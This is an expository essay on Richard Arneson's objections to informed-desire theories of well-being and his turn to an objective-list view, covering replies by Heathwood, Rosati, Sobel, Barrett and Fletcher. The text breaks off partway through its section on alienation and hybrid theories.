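# Arneson's objections to informed-desire theories of well-being

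## Informed-desire theories and Arneson's change of mind

Well-being, also called welfare or prudential value, is how good a life is for the person who lives it. Anyone who wants to know whether an act benefits or harms somebody needs an account of well-being, as does anyone who thinks governments should make people's lives go better. One popular account ties well-being to desire. In its simplest version, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. More careful versions instead count what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and thought about them clearly.

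Richard Arneson, a political philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, defended one of the careful versions of the informed-desire theory around 1990 and later gave it up. In *Human Flourishing Versus Desire Satisfaction*, Arneson (1999) begins by asking what a person seeks when she tries to lead the life that is best for her, which may differ from the morally best life. He imagines a life of perfect altruism and moral correctness that is "pure hell" for the person living it, with one horrible headache after another, no worthwhile achievements, and an agonizing death at a young age. Someone who wishes a friend's new baby a good life does not have such a life in mind, however much good it might do for others. Arneson allows that the right theory could still show that morality and self-interest always coincide, but he thinks this would be surprising and that nobody should assume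 it at the start.

### Three families of theory

Most of the debate uses Parfit's (1984) classification from *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*. Hedonists hold that the best life for someone is the one that makes him happiest, so only the quality of his experience ultimately matters. Desire theorists hold that the best life is the one that best fulfils his desires, whether or not he ever learns of it. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's candidates for the good things include knowledge, rational activity and being a good parent.

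In one of Parfit's cases, a man strongly wants other people not to deceive him, and they deceive him without his ever finding out. A hedonist sees no harm in this, as long as his experience stays the same. A desire theorist thinks his life has gone worse, because he wanted something about his life to be true and it was false. An objective-list theorist may agree but will reverse the explanation, holding that people want not to be deceived because deception is bad for them. Two theorists could therefore agree about how well every actual life goes and still disagree about what makes any of those lives good.

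Desire theories are the main form of subjectivism, the view that things are good for a person only because of the attitudes she has or would have in better conditions. Much of their appeal comes from Peter Railton's 1986 claim that whatever is good for someone must have some connection with what he would find attractive, at least if he were rational and aware. It is hard to see how to benefit a person by giving her things to which she will always be indifferent. Economists had their own reasons for adopting desire theories. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* recounts that A. C. Pigou and other early welfare economists took welfare to consist of states of consciousness and used desires to measure them. Their successors dropped the states of consciousness and treated the satisfaction of preferences as welfare itself.

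### Why desire theorists turned to information

The simplest desire theory is the actual-desire theory, which counts the desires a person actually has. *The Problem of Defective Desires* (Heathwood 2005) states a precise version that covers only basic desires, meaning desires for something for its own sake. Someone who wants to switch on the stereo only to hear a record benefits from hearing the music, not from switching on the stereo. Every satisfied basic desire is good in itself for the person, every frustrated one is bad, and the size of the good or harm equals the strength of the desire. The welfare in a life is the sum of these values.

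The standard objection to this theory is that people want things that are bad for them. In a case that Heathwood takes from Thomas Carson, a thirsty person wants to drink from a river, not knowing that the water is polluted and will make her ill. If she drinks, she will get what she wants but be worse off. Counting only basic desires does not solve the problem, because she may want her thirst quenched for its own sake, and polluted water will quench it.

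The natural explanation is that she wants to drink only because she does not know about the pollution. Many desire theorists therefore replaced the desires a person has with the desires she would have if she knew more. Philosophers call this imagined change in the person idealization. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher, had already formulated such a view, on which a man's good is what he would now desire if he had all the consequences of his options "accurately foreseen and adequately realised in imagination". But information alone does not cover every case. A person who knows that she needs the dentist may still want to stay away because of weakness of will. This is one reason the fuller formulas require clear and rational thought as well as facts.

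Idealization offered a way to correct people's desires without deciding what is worth desiring. Sidgwick noted that the ideal element in his formula was "entirely interpretable in terms of fact" and brought in no judgement of value. A theorist needs only facts about the river and a prediction of how the thirsty person would react to them. But Parfit points out that Sidgwick went on to reject the formula, because he thought a person's good is what he would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason. That view does bring in a judgement about what there is reason to want.

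Heathwood, a desire theorist, denies that the river case calls for any of this. He replies that a desire can be good to satisfy in itself and bad to satisfy all things considered. Suppose, using invented numbers, that her desire to quench her thirst has a strength of 5 and the illness would frustrate other desires with a total strength of 40. This stretch of her life then scores −5 if she stays thirsty and 5 − 40 = −35 if she drinks, so the actual-desire theory already implies that she should not drink. Heathwood adds that if we consider only the first few minutes after the drink, before the illness sets in, she is better off than she would have been with a parched throat. Drinking was therefore good for her in one way, and the theory is right to count it.

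This reply seems correct about the river. It also doesn't require the theorist to guess whether the fully informed person really would lose her desire. A desire theorist can therefore fall back on this reply if idealization causes problems of its own. But idealization remained the usual response, and Arneson had adopted it.

### The formula and its conditions

Informed-desire theories share a general form:

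*x is good for S if and only if S would desire x for its own sake under conditions C.*

The formula excludes some things S now wants and includes some she has never thought of wanting. Its content depends almost entirely on how C is specified, and the leading theorists specified it differently.

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), applied the test to whole lives. A person's good depends on the plan of life she would choose after careful reflection, if she knew every relevant fact and had imagined living out each plan open to her. She would choose the plan that best realizes her more fundamental desires. A particular desire, such as the desire to become a doctor, matters because of its place in that plan.

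In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt tests desires one at a time, by a process he calls "cognitive psychotherapy". The person repeatedly represents the relevant information to herself, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time, to see whether the desire survives. The thirsty person would picture the sickness again and again while looking at the water. Her wish to drink would be rational if it persisted, whatever anyone else thought of its object, and not rational if it faded. Brandt's C is therefore a causal process, and nobody can settle its outcome in advance by asking what is valuable.

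In *Well-Being* (1986), James Griffin describes an informed desire as one that a person forms by appreciating the true nature of the thing desired. Someone may know a great many facts about a thing without appreciating it. It is doubtful how far Griffin's view belongs with those of Rawls and Brandt. Arneson lists the three together in his notes, but adds that the position Griffin ends up defending is complex and "not unambiguously a full-information account".

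Griffin also saw a difficulty in the general form. He might want caviar if he fully appreciated its taste, but giving it to him now, with his palate untrained, would be no favour. The formula relies on what a person would desire if informed, and the informed person may be so different from the actual one that her desires are a poor guide to what would benefit the actual one.

Railton's version avoids this by separating the person who does the wanting from the person whose good is in question:

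*x is good for S if and only if S+, a version of S with full information and no errors of reasoning, would want S to want x in S's actual circumstances.*

S+ is known as an ideal advisor. She knows S's character and situation as well as the objects of desire. She may love caviar herself, but she need not want S to want it, because she knows that S has never tasted it and would gag. Writers differ slightly over how to describe what she wants. Railton asks what the informed self would want the actual self to want or pursue, while Heathwood asks simply what the informed self would want for the actual self. Zhuang, in *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, restates the view along Railton's lines to argue against it.

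### Arneson's view in 1989

Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, takes welfare to be the satisfaction of preferences, weighted by how much each matters to the person. The preferences that count must be self-interested, meaning what she prefers insofar as she seeks her own advantage, and must be for things she wants for their own sake. They must also be "ideally considered", meaning the preferences she would have if she knew everything pertinent and thought the matter through calmly, clearly and without mistakes. This is an informed-desire theory, and his note to the passage cites Rawls and Brandt.

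Arneson had also noticed a problem close to the one about caviar, and credited it to an earlier article by Griffin. His solution was to run the deliberation twice. A person's first-best preferences are those she would have if ideal deliberation could correct her actual preferences without effort or expense. Her second-best preferences take account of how hard her present tastes are to correct, how much effort and expense it would take to educate her out of them, and how likely it is that anyone will try. His example is a birthday present for someone with an incurable liking for cheap thrills. Ideal deliberation might favour a volume of Shelley, but a friend who wants to do the most for his welfare should probably bring a bottle of jug wine. The second stage, like Railton's advisor, takes account of the actual person's limitations.

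Arneson needed a definition of welfare for his work on justice, where he asked what egalitarians should want to make equal. Ronald Dworkin had argued in 1981 for equality of resources and against equality of welfare. Arneson rejected both. If two people receive identical shares and one must spend most of hers on crutches, equal resources leave her much less able to pursue her aims. Equal welfare is also the wrong goal, because people can end up with different levels of welfare through their own choices. Two people in the same position may gamble for high stakes, and one may lose. Or one may look after his own interests while the other devotes herself to saving the whales. The resulting gap doesn't call for compensation in either case.

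His answer was equal opportunity for welfare. In his model, each person entering adulthood faces a tree of possible choices, and each complete path through the tree has an expected amount of preference satisfaction. Opportunities are equal when everyone's best path has the same expected value, everyone's second-best path has the same expected value, and so on down, with an adjustment for people who are worse at choosing through no fault of their own. The preferences that count are people's second-best preferences.

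This measure also had a political advantage. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, examines papers from 1990 in which Arneson recommended it as a public standard for a society whose members disagree about the good life. The measure stays close to each person's own view of her interests, correcting only for ignorance and bad reasoning, and does not commit the state to any particular picture of a good life. Arneson described it as an "empty basket" that each individual fills according to her own considered evaluations.

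In 1989 Arneson rejected Amartya Sen's alternative, which was to judge people's positions by their capabilities, the valuable things they are able to do or be. Arneson answered that he may or may not be capable of trekking to the South Pole or dining at the most expensive restaurant in Omsk, and that it matters "not one bit" to him, because he has no desire to do either. Calling a capability valuable for someone who would not value it after ideal deliberation would require some form of perfectionism, here the view that certain ways of living or developing are good for people independently of their preferences. He thought any such doctrine indefensible. In a footnote to that sentence, however, he conceded that a preference-based theory seems to need an account of how preferences form in a healthy way, and that this account cannot itself rest on preferences.

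The concession is less surprising given Arneson's earlier work. In *Description of Research*, he recalls that his doctoral dissertation, none of which he published, criticized Rawls from a broadly perfectionist standpoint for failing to put an objective account of well-being at the centre of a theory of justice. So his change of mind in the 1990s was in part a return to his earlier view.

Arneson had not yet changed sides when he added a postscript to the 1989 paper in 1995, although he calls his conception of welfare "objectivist" there. He uses the word because a person's actual beliefs and desires do not fix how well off she is, and she could be dead wrong about it. But he still defined welfare by what she would prefer after ideal deliberation, which makes the view subjectivist in the sense defined earlier. His discussion of Dickens's Tiny Tim does show that he felt the pull of the other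 side. Tim is poor and disabled but so cheerful that he might score highly on any measure of satisfaction, yet many people would count him among society's unfortunates.

Arneson broke with informed-desire theories in 1999. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* (2026), a study of how his theory of welfare developed, traces the change to three difficulties: preferences that adapt to deprivation, false beliefs about one's own good, and desires that have nothing to do with one's own good. In Arneson's summary, the 1999 paper makes two claims, which he describes as separate and independent. The first is that every theory that identifies welfare with satisfying preferences or desires is false, including the informed versions he used to defend. The second is that treating people fairly does not consist in promoting their welfare, as measured by the satisfaction of their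 desires, to a tolerable degree.

The second claim does not follow from the first. Someone could accept that desire satisfaction is the wrong account of what makes a life good and still want public institutions to use it as their measure, because citizens who disagree about the good can all accept a measure that leaves open what is good. That was much of Arneson's own case in 1990, and the second claim rules it out.

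## Why informed desires can miss a person's good

To refute an informed-desire theory, Arneson needs cases in which a person knows every relevant fact, reasons without error, and still wants things that do not make her life better. Ignorant or weak-willed people do not work as examples, because the theory already corrects their desires.

### Worthless aims that survive full information

Rawls supplied the best-known case himself. He imagined a man of great talent whose only desire is to count blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. The man need not be mistaken about anything. He may know exactly what else he could do with his talents and how little the count matters to anyone, and still prefer to count. An informed-desire theory then implies that counting grass is the best life for him. Rawls accepted that implication, but critics think it refutes the theory:

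1. If an informed-desire theory is true, whatever a person would want for its own sake with full information and clear thinking is good for her.
2. A person could have full information, think clearly, and still want only worthless things.
3. Getting only worthless things does not make a person's life go well, however much she wants them.
4. So no informed-desire theory is true.

A desire theorist cannot easily deny the second premise. The claim that no fully informed man would go on counting grass is a prediction about psychology, and neither Rawls's conditions nor Brandt's guarantee that it is true. The theorist could add a condition that rules out pointless aims, but then the theory would rely on a judgement about which aims are worth having, and desire theorists adopted idealization partly to avoid such judgements.

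The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, which Arneson supports with a more troubling case than the grass-counter. People who live in extreme poverty or under oppression often want very little, because they have learned to hope only for what they can get. As *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* recounts, Arneson first asked what such people would want after ideal deliberation. With full information and a calm mind, they might well want freedom, education or dignity, and an informed-desire theory would then count their absence as a loss. But he then considered someone whom a "horrible preference-affecting injustice" has damaged beyond repair. She could learn all the facts, think about them without error, and still wholeheartedly endorse her narrow desires. If she gets the little she wants, the theory implies that she has a good life.

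Arneson's 2006 essay *Desire Formation and Human Good* adds the case of a pill that replaces demanding desires with easy ones. The pill is awkward for desire theories, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a woman wants to write a good novel (strength 10), keep her close friends (8) and learn Mandarin (6). She keeps her friends and learns Mandarin, but the novel fails. If satisfied desires add their strength and frustrated desires subtract it, she scores 8 + 6 − 10 = 4. The pill would replace all three desires with easily satisfied desires for sweet tea, sunny afternoons and a tidy desk. At the same strengths, she would score 10 + 8 + 6 = 24. Even if the new desires were only half as strong, she would score 12. By this measure she should take the pill, although she would stop caring about her friends.

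Idealization does not obviously help, because she could be fully informed about novels and tea both before and after she takes the pill. A defender of ideal advisors might reply that her present advisor, who still cares about novels and friends, would not want her to take it. But her later advisor might be glad she did, so the defender needs a reason to favor the earlier one. If the reason is that a person's present desires take priority, it also applies to the grass-counter, whose advisor could tell him to refuse a pill that would give him richer interests.

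Arneson concedes that such cases have little force unless someone can show that some aims are objectively better than others. Without such a ranking, the pill is an easy way to make somebody better off, and a desire theorist can reasonably recommend it.

Heathwood gives roughly this reply about the grass-counter. He is defending the actual-desire theory, but an informed-desire theorist can use the same reply. He asks what it could mean to call the man's aim pointless. The man wants to count grass for its own sake, so it doesn't fail as a means to something else. Nor is it morally bad, like a terrorist's aim. It may be morally neutral, but so are playing the piano and collecting stamps. Finally, "pointless" might mean that counting grass lacks excellence. Heathwood agrees that it does, and that the man's life is worse for it, but he measures excellence on a different scale from well-being,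 as he does virtue and dignity. A life can score low on those scales while the person living it is well off, and keeping this man from counting grass would probably harm him.

Heathwood also gives the example of twin brothers who spend an hour in a dentist's waiting room. One enjoys the piped music while the other listens to a Mozart piano concerto through headphones. Their desires to hear their music are equally strong, and they enjoy it equally. Even if Mozart is more worthy of desire, Heathwood sees no reason to think that the first brother is worse off. This seems right for an hour in a waiting room, but it is less clearly right for a whole life, as in the grass-counter's case.

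The pill is not much of a problem for Heathwood either. He denies that a desire is defective just because it came about in an objectionable way. He also grants that someone who will never be able to afford concerts and fine dinners is probably better off keeping cheap tastes. He could easily go on to recommend the pill, at least as far as well-being goes.

Anyone who accepts all this can reject the third premise, so the argument is not a proof. But the reply is much less convincing for the woman with irreversible damage. Heathwood could say that the injustice harmed her by leaving her with fewer or weaker desires to satisfy. But if her few desires are strong, he would have to say that she lost excellence or dignity but no well-being, and it is more natural to say that the injustice made her life worse for her. Critics may also suspect that he has defined well-being so narrowly that no example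 could count against his theory. He anticipates this complaint and answers that he thinks the simple actual-desire theory is probably false, because of a different objection.

### Desires that are not about one's own good

The objection Heathwood has in mind comes from Parfit, who imagines meeting a stranger with what seems to be a fatal disease and strongly wanting him to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit ever hearing of it. Parfit got what he wanted, but it is hard to believe that this made his own life better. In Arneson's example from 1999, someone sees a televised appeal for famine relief and forms a strong desire to help starving people far away. Learning more about the famine won't remove this desire and may strengthen it. Griffin, himself a defender of informed desires, complained that "one's desires spread themselves so widely over the world".

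A desire theory therefore needs some way to pick out the desires that bear on a person's own good. One proposal is to count only desires about her own life. This includes too many desires, since a desire to sacrifice one's life for others is about one's own life. Heathwood (2019) argues in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* that it also excludes too many. If a fan badly wants his team to win, the win is good for him, although his desire is about the team. Another proposal, from Mark Overvold, counts only desires for things that could not happen unless the person existed at the time. But a person must exist to do her duty, so the proposal would count a self-sacrificing act of duty as a benefit to her whenever she wanted to perform it.

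A theorist might instead let each person decide which of her desires concern her own good. Arneson thinks this makes the theory circular, because she could not decide without already having some idea of her good that did not come from her desires. His own formula from 1989 seems open to the same charge. It counted what a person prefers insofar as she seeks her own advantage, which amounts to this:

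*x is good for S if and only if S would, after ideal deliberation, want x insofar as she seeks what is good for S.*

The phrase "good for S" appears on both sides of the formula, so it cannot explain what makes something good for S. Arneson notes that Griffin also acknowledged this worry about circularity but suggested that it might not be decisive.

The boldest response is to let all these desires count. In *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, Lukas defends this unrestricted theory and urges people drawn to the desire approach not to give it up because of this problem alone. Defenders of the unrestricted theory must accept that the stranger's recovery benefits Parfit.

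In a 2019 paper, Heathwood tries to keep other-regarding desires without counting every case of self-sacrifice as a gain. He distinguishes two senses of "want". In the behavioural sense, people want whatever they are disposed to try to get, so they want to do anything they do voluntarily. In the other sense, they want only what genuinely attracts them. Suppose two friends both long for the last slice of pizza, and one pretends to be full so that the other can have it, and never regrets it. He got what he most wanted in the behavioural sense, yet he plainly gave something up. According to Heathwood, this is because the slice attracted him and the sacrifice did not, and only attraction matters to well-being.

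Heathwood's distinction works well for people who help others out of duty and without enthusiasm, but less well for the famine case. A viewer who feels warm sympathy may be strongly attracted to the thought of the victims eating, so the distinction gives no reason to exclude her desire. Heathwood would accept that result in some cases, since he thinks that people who truly care about others can be worse off when those others suffer. That is plausible for a parent or a close friend, but much less so for a viewer who turns off the television and never learns what happened.

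Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, looks instead at the person for whose sake someone wants a thing. A father may want his daughter to win a prize for her sake, or for his own. In both cases the same man wants the same event, and he may want it just as strongly. Barrett concludes that the usual description of a desire leaves something out. It mentions an agent A, an object x and a strength s, and he adds a target t, the person for whose sake A wants x. His theory is then:

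*x is good for A to the extent that A wants x, as a basic desire, for A's own sake.*

The famine viewer presumably wants the victims to eat for their sake, so their eating does not benefit her. But a parent may want a child to be safe partly for the parent's own sake, and on Barrett's view the child's safety then benefits both of them. An informed-desire theorist could also apply Barrett's condition to the desires a person would have if she knew more.

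Barrett cites Arneson's 1999 paper when he discusses the charge that his theory is circular, which it would be if wanting something for A's sake just meant wanting what is good for A. He answers that the target of a desire is a psychological fact about the person who has it. It does not depend on what is good for anyone, since people can want things for a friend's sake that do the friend no good. Nor does wanting something for someone's sake require believing that it would make that person better off. A parent might tell a thriving but wicked adult child, "I want you to be good for your own sake, even if it makes you worse off."

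That answers the charge of circularity, but the parent's remark raises another difficulty. If a parent can want virtue for a child's sake without thinking that it would benefit the child, the child could presumably want virtue for her own sake without thinking so either. Barrett's theory implies that virtue would then benefit her, at least in one respect, even if she sincerely denies it. Barrett accepts that becoming morally upright benefits someone who wants it for her own sake, and compares it to success in any other personal project. But his example suggests that "for her sake" covers more than well-being, and if so, his condition still counts too many desires as relevant to well-being. It does much better than the alternatives, though, and the scope problem no longer looks like a reason to abandon desire theories.

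Arneson's own theory also faces this problem. He grants that an objective list may well include the satisfaction of a person's important basic desires, and anyone who accepts such a list must still decide whether the desire to end a famine is one of them. Arneson's defence is that the problem then affects only one item on the list, while for a desire theorist it affects the whole of well-being, but this gives his theory only a modest advantage.

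### Whether an ideal advisor has authority

So far the objections have granted that a person's fully informed desires are in some sense her own. Connie Rosati questioned this in a 1995 article, *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, which Arneson cites several times in his notes. Norlin (1995) reviewed the article when it appeared and sets out two arguments from it. The first goes roughly like this:

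1. A person's good must connect with what she cares about.
2. An ideal advisor who fully understood all the lives open to her would need emotional capacities that she may lack, and so might care about quite different things.
3. She may have no reason to care about what such an advisor wants for her.
4. So the advisor's wants do not settle what is good for her.

Suppose someone freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor must be able to empathize with the friends to understand how this makes them feel, and an empathetic advisor may want her to be kinder. But if she lacks empathy herself, she may not care what the advisor wants. Norlin compares her to a person who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of himself would order the chocolate pie.

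Railton starts from something close to the first premise, so the argument is awkward for him. But Arneson cannot use the premise to support his own view, because he holds that some things are good for people whatever their attitudes. He can use it only to argue that informed-desire theories fail by their own standards.

Rosati's second argument is that an ideal advisor may be impossible. A person can easily compare licorice and peach ice cream because trying one flavour does not change her. But a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness each cultivate some sensibilities and stifle others, and only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate each life from the inside. An advisor who could appreciate both might have to be so changeable that she had no stable character from which to prefer either. Norlin thinks that Rosati raises serious puzzles but does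 not prove that such an advisor could not exist.

Arneson credits another of his objections to Donald Hubin's 1996 article *Hypothetical Motivation*. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes Hubin as relying on a person's actual basic desires, so he need not give authority to desires she would have only if she were better informed. Suppose that full knowledge of marine biology would give a woman a passion for sea cucumbers. If only actual basic desires have authority, that passion has no bearing on her good, because she doesn't have it. Information can still help her find out what would satisfy the desires she does have. If she gets something she thought she wanted and is disappointed, Hubin takes this as a sign that she had no basic desire for it.

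Arneson also cites Allan Gibbard's *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), but notes that Gibbard was discussing Brandt's analysis, not an ideal-advisor theory. This matters because the two kinds of theory use information differently. In Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy, a woman who wants children might lose that desire after repeatedly and accurately picturing everything that can go wrong in childbirth. Her original desire would then fail Brandt's test, even though it need not have involved any mistake. An ideal advisor could recognize that the pictures had put her off and allow for this when considering what to want for the actual woman, but the same information would have shaped the attitudes she used to make that allowance.

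Several replies try to bring the informed person closer to the actual one. Rosati objects that full-information theories identify a person with her current motives and so cannot handle her ideals about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu (1997) responds by counting those ideals among her motives. This helps someone who wishes she had more empathy, since an empathetic advisor would then be closer to her own ideal, but it doesn't help someone who has no such wish.

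Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to theories that require complete information. Desire theorists could instead appeal to what a person would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing, and Rosati might accept that. But this makes Arneson's case of irreversible damage harder to answer. If injustice has left a woman unable to appreciate a freer life, a theory limited to what she can appreciate will tend to imply that satisfying her narrow desires is good for her. A theory that assumes more understanding than she is capable of may give a better verdict, but only by relying on the desires of someone very unlike her. Desire theorists have to choose how much understanding to assume, and it is hard to see how they could do so without some prior view about which desires are worth correcting.

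Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, avoids the choice by defending the actual-desire theory. He argues that false or missing beliefs give no good reason to replace a person's desires with informed ones. On this view a person needs no advisor, so the question of the advisor's authority does not arise. But Murphy then cannot say that people's good is what they would want if they knew better, even when their low hopes rest on ignorance. He can say only that they might satisfy more desires if they learned more.

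Sobel defends idealization against David Enoch, who asked in 2005 why a subjectivist should idealize at all. People check the batteries in a watch because there is a correct time for it to show. If desires create a person's good, Enoch argued, there is no correct answer for better-informed desires to get closer to. Sobel replies that a person can still be right or wrong about what each option would be like. A woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. In a sense, she wants only the marriage she imagines, not the one she would really have. Information makes her desire a response to the actual marriage, and nobody has to judge beforehand whether that marriage is worth wanting.

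Arneson also denies that a good must be alien to someone who does not yet want it. A person who has never tried butter pecan ice cream might love it, and that is enough for it to suit them. Visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and it would be odd for them to avoid asking because the answer might give them new desires.

This is a good answer to Enoch, and it explains why subjectivists might care about information, but it is less helpful against Rosati. Sobel's main example is a careful tasting to find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best, and Rosati objected that choosing a life is not like choosing a flavour. Sobel, who raised similar doubts in 1994, does not try to answer her here. He grants that idealization loses its rationale to the extent that it cannot give a person an accurate forecast of what her options would be like.

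## The objective list and whether a good must be endorsed

As an alternative to informed-desire theories, Arneson proposes an objective list of goods, on which a life goes better the more of those goods it contains. He gives enjoyment, achievement, knowledge, and relationships of love and friendship as likely entries. He does not claim that this list is complete, and he regards how to weigh the entries against one another as a large unsolved problem. But he holds that there are facts about what is good for a person, and that she can be wrong about them.

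A person's attitudes still matter on this view, because some entries on the list consist partly of attitudes. Enjoying a concert, for example, requires liking something about it. In 1999 Arneson allowed that the list might also include the satisfaction of a person's important aims, and which aims count as important depends on how she ranks them. He denied only that her attitudes determine what belongs on the list.

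### Whether a list is a theory

A subjectivist could produce much the same list, since most people want knowledge, friendship and achievement. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), L. W. Sumner therefore objected that a list of good things does not explain what makes them good for people, which is what subjectivists and objectivists disagree about.

Xian and Mao set out Arneson's reply in *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism*. Even if the subjectivist's list matches the objectivist's, the subjectivist's is provisional. If people under the right conditions stopped caring about friendship, he would have to remove it. The objectivist would keep it, because he included friendship on the ground that there is the strongest reason to think it valuable, whatever people's attitudes to it.

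This shows that the theories differ, but it leaves Sumner without an explanation of what makes friendship good. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, distinguishes enumerative theories, which specify what is good for people, from explanatory theories, which say why those things are good. The Ten Commandments enumerate wrong acts, while the divine-command theory explains what makes an act wrong. Desire theories are explanatory, and objective-list theories are enumerative. Hedonism is also enumerative, since it in effect has a list with one entry. A hedonist may think it a basic fact that pleasure is good for people, and few would deny that he has a theory of well-being. Sumner is right that a list leaves open why its items are good, but it can still be a theory of well-being.

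### Three endorsement constraints

Many philosophers who accept that some things are objectively worth having still think these things benefit a person only if she favours them in some way, a condition known as the endorsement constraint. Will Kymlicka gave it a well-known form in 1989, when he wrote that his life goes better only if he leads it "from the inside", according to his own beliefs about value. Arneson examined three versions of the constraint in 1999.

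Ronald Dworkin distinguished two ways in which endorsement might matter. On the additive view, love or achievement already makes a life better, and endorsing it brings a further benefit. On the constitutive view, which Dworkin preferred, nothing makes a life better in itself unless the person endorses it. He imagined a misanthrope whom others love deeply. The man thinks their love worthless, so according to Dworkin it does not improve his life.

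Griffin reached a similar condition from within the informed-desire tradition. A fully informed version of a man might want him to study quantum physics, although the actual man has no interest in it. Griffin held that studying it would benefit the man only if he had come to want it by the time he did it. This partly answers Rosati's worry about authority, because an advisor's wishes could no longer make something good for a person who stayed indifferent to it.

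Arneson answered both endorsement constraints with the case of Samantha, who writes an excellent poem but denies that it has any value or improves her life, because of "a shallow and silly aesthetic theory" that she accepted without reflection. As Arneson reads them, both constraints imply that the poem does not benefit her if she refuses to endorse it, however bad her reasons are. He finds this unreasonable, since people can refuse to endorse a good for confused reasons or for none. Consistent with the additive view, he agrees that Samantha would be better off if she took pride in the poem, because a well-grounded sense of accomplishment is also a good.

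A defender of the constraint might say that the poem is a fine achievement but not good for Samantha. Arneson asks us to compare two lives that are alike except that one contains excellent poetry. He thinks most people would judge that life better for the person living it. He also suspects that the constraint seems plausible because people who see no value in a thing usually get less out of it, but it doesn't follow that they get nothing.

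The appeal to most people's judgement will not persuade a critic like Heathwood, who could say that they are really judging how excellent the life is. A case from Kelley's *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments against Judgment Subjectivism* (2021) is harder to dismiss. As a graduate student, Felicity becomes convinced that nothing is good or bad for anyone. She goes on to have a happy marriage, loving children, many friends and a successful career, and plays the piano expertly. If endorsing something means judging that it is good for oneself, she endorses none of this, yet she plainly benefits from some of it. Kelley also describes Mallory, who holds the same view and whose captors torture her every day. The torture harms Mallory even though she believes that nothing is bad for anyone. Kelley directs these cases at Dale Dorsey's theory, on which a person's suitably corrected beliefs about her own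 good determine what it is, but they count equally against Dworkin.

Cases like Felicity's do not count against the weakest version of the endorsement constraint, because she wants and enjoys much of what she has. That version requires only "some positive, affirmative attitude toward that element of her life", so simply liking it would be enough. Arneson therefore changed the example. Samantha deeply loves someone who loves her in return, but she holds a Stoic view that emotional attachments make a life worse. She neither endorses the relationship nor wants it, and she is equally detached from her other achievements. She is not unhappy, because she gets plenty of pleasure and satisfaction elsewhere. The weak constraint implies that the love has no value for her well-being, which Arneson thinks very implausible.

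Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, also defends an objective list but doubts that this case is coherent. He says Samantha cannot deeply love the other person unless she somehow endorses the relationship. His own discussion of friendship suggests a reply. Wanting a friend to be happy, he notes, does not imply having wanted the friendship, and Samantha could likewise care intensely about someone while wishing she did not. But Reichlin has a point, because it is hard to picture deep love in someone who neither enjoys the other's company nor wants it. If Samantha has either attitude, a defender of the weak constraint can say that she meets it.

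Thomas Hurka has a better case for Arneson's purpose. In *On ‘Hybrid’ Theories of Personal Good* (2019), he imagines that Tiger Woods plays golf only for the money and would happily count blades of grass if it paid more. Woods has a life full of pleasure and enjoys walking down the fairways in the sunshine, but he takes no pleasure in the golf itself and does not want it for its own sake. Hurka thinks Woods's life is still considerably better than if he had earned the same money, with the same motives, by counting grass. The case is easy to imagine, and the excellence of the golf seems to make some difference to how well his life goes. A reader who is unsure whether it does will probably be unsure about Samantha's poem too.

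Arneson concluded that the goods in a person's life "need not be tinged with enjoyment nor colored by desire". On his view, neither desiring a thing nor enjoying it is necessary or sufficient for it to be good for that person. This is consistent with his putting enjoyment on the list, because he can say that a man who enjoys counting grass benefits from the enjoyment but not from the counting.

### How the list changed

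Defenders of the weak constraint could still object that someone who had every good on the list but cared for none of them would be miserable and have a poor life. Arneson answered in 1999 that the list would include certain kinds of subjective satisfaction, and that nobody's well-being would count as satisfactory overall without enough of them, however well she did in other ways. Samantha meets this requirement because she can get satisfaction from simple pleasures unrelated to her poetry or her love.

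He later revised both parts of this picture. In his 2006 essay *Desire Formation and Human Good*, he left desire satisfaction off the list, so he no longer had to say which desires bear on a person's own good. Someone who succeeds in a worthwhile lifelong project still benefits, but because the success is an achievement, not because it satisfies a desire. In his more recent summary, Arneson says he is inclined towards a "bare objective list" with no thresholds. On this view, falling below some level of one good cannot by itself stop a life from being good overall, and a person who already has a great deal of a good gains as much from more of it as anyone else. A life's shape, such as a rise from rags to riches, does not make it better either.

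Losing the threshold changes the verdict on some lives. Suppose a composer scores 60 for achievement, 25 for love and 2 for enjoyment, and that a satisfactory life needs a total of at least 50. If such a life also needs at least 10 for enjoyment, hers is unsatisfactory despite a total of 87. On the bare list, it is a very good life. Arneson can therefore no longer tell critics that a nearly joyless life is automatically deficient, only that it would be better with more joy. Hurka describes a gentler structure, in which extra enjoyment counts for more when a life has much more achievement than enjoyment, but a bare list excludes that too.

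### Alienation and hybrid theories

The joyless composer illustrates a complaint that goes back to Railton, who called it an "intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that it might fail to engage him at all. Fletcher accepts that this complaint applies to some lists. If only certain social roles and kinds of work were good for people, a person could loathe everything in her life and still be doing well. His own list contains achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue, and he argues that each has a favourable attitude as a necessary part. For example, having a friend requires some affection for that person, and achieving something requires having aimed at it.

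Fletcher's reply relies on a distinction between two claims:

1. Nothing is good for a person unless she has a favourable attitude to it.
2. Whether a person has a certain good at all depends partly on her favourable attitudes.

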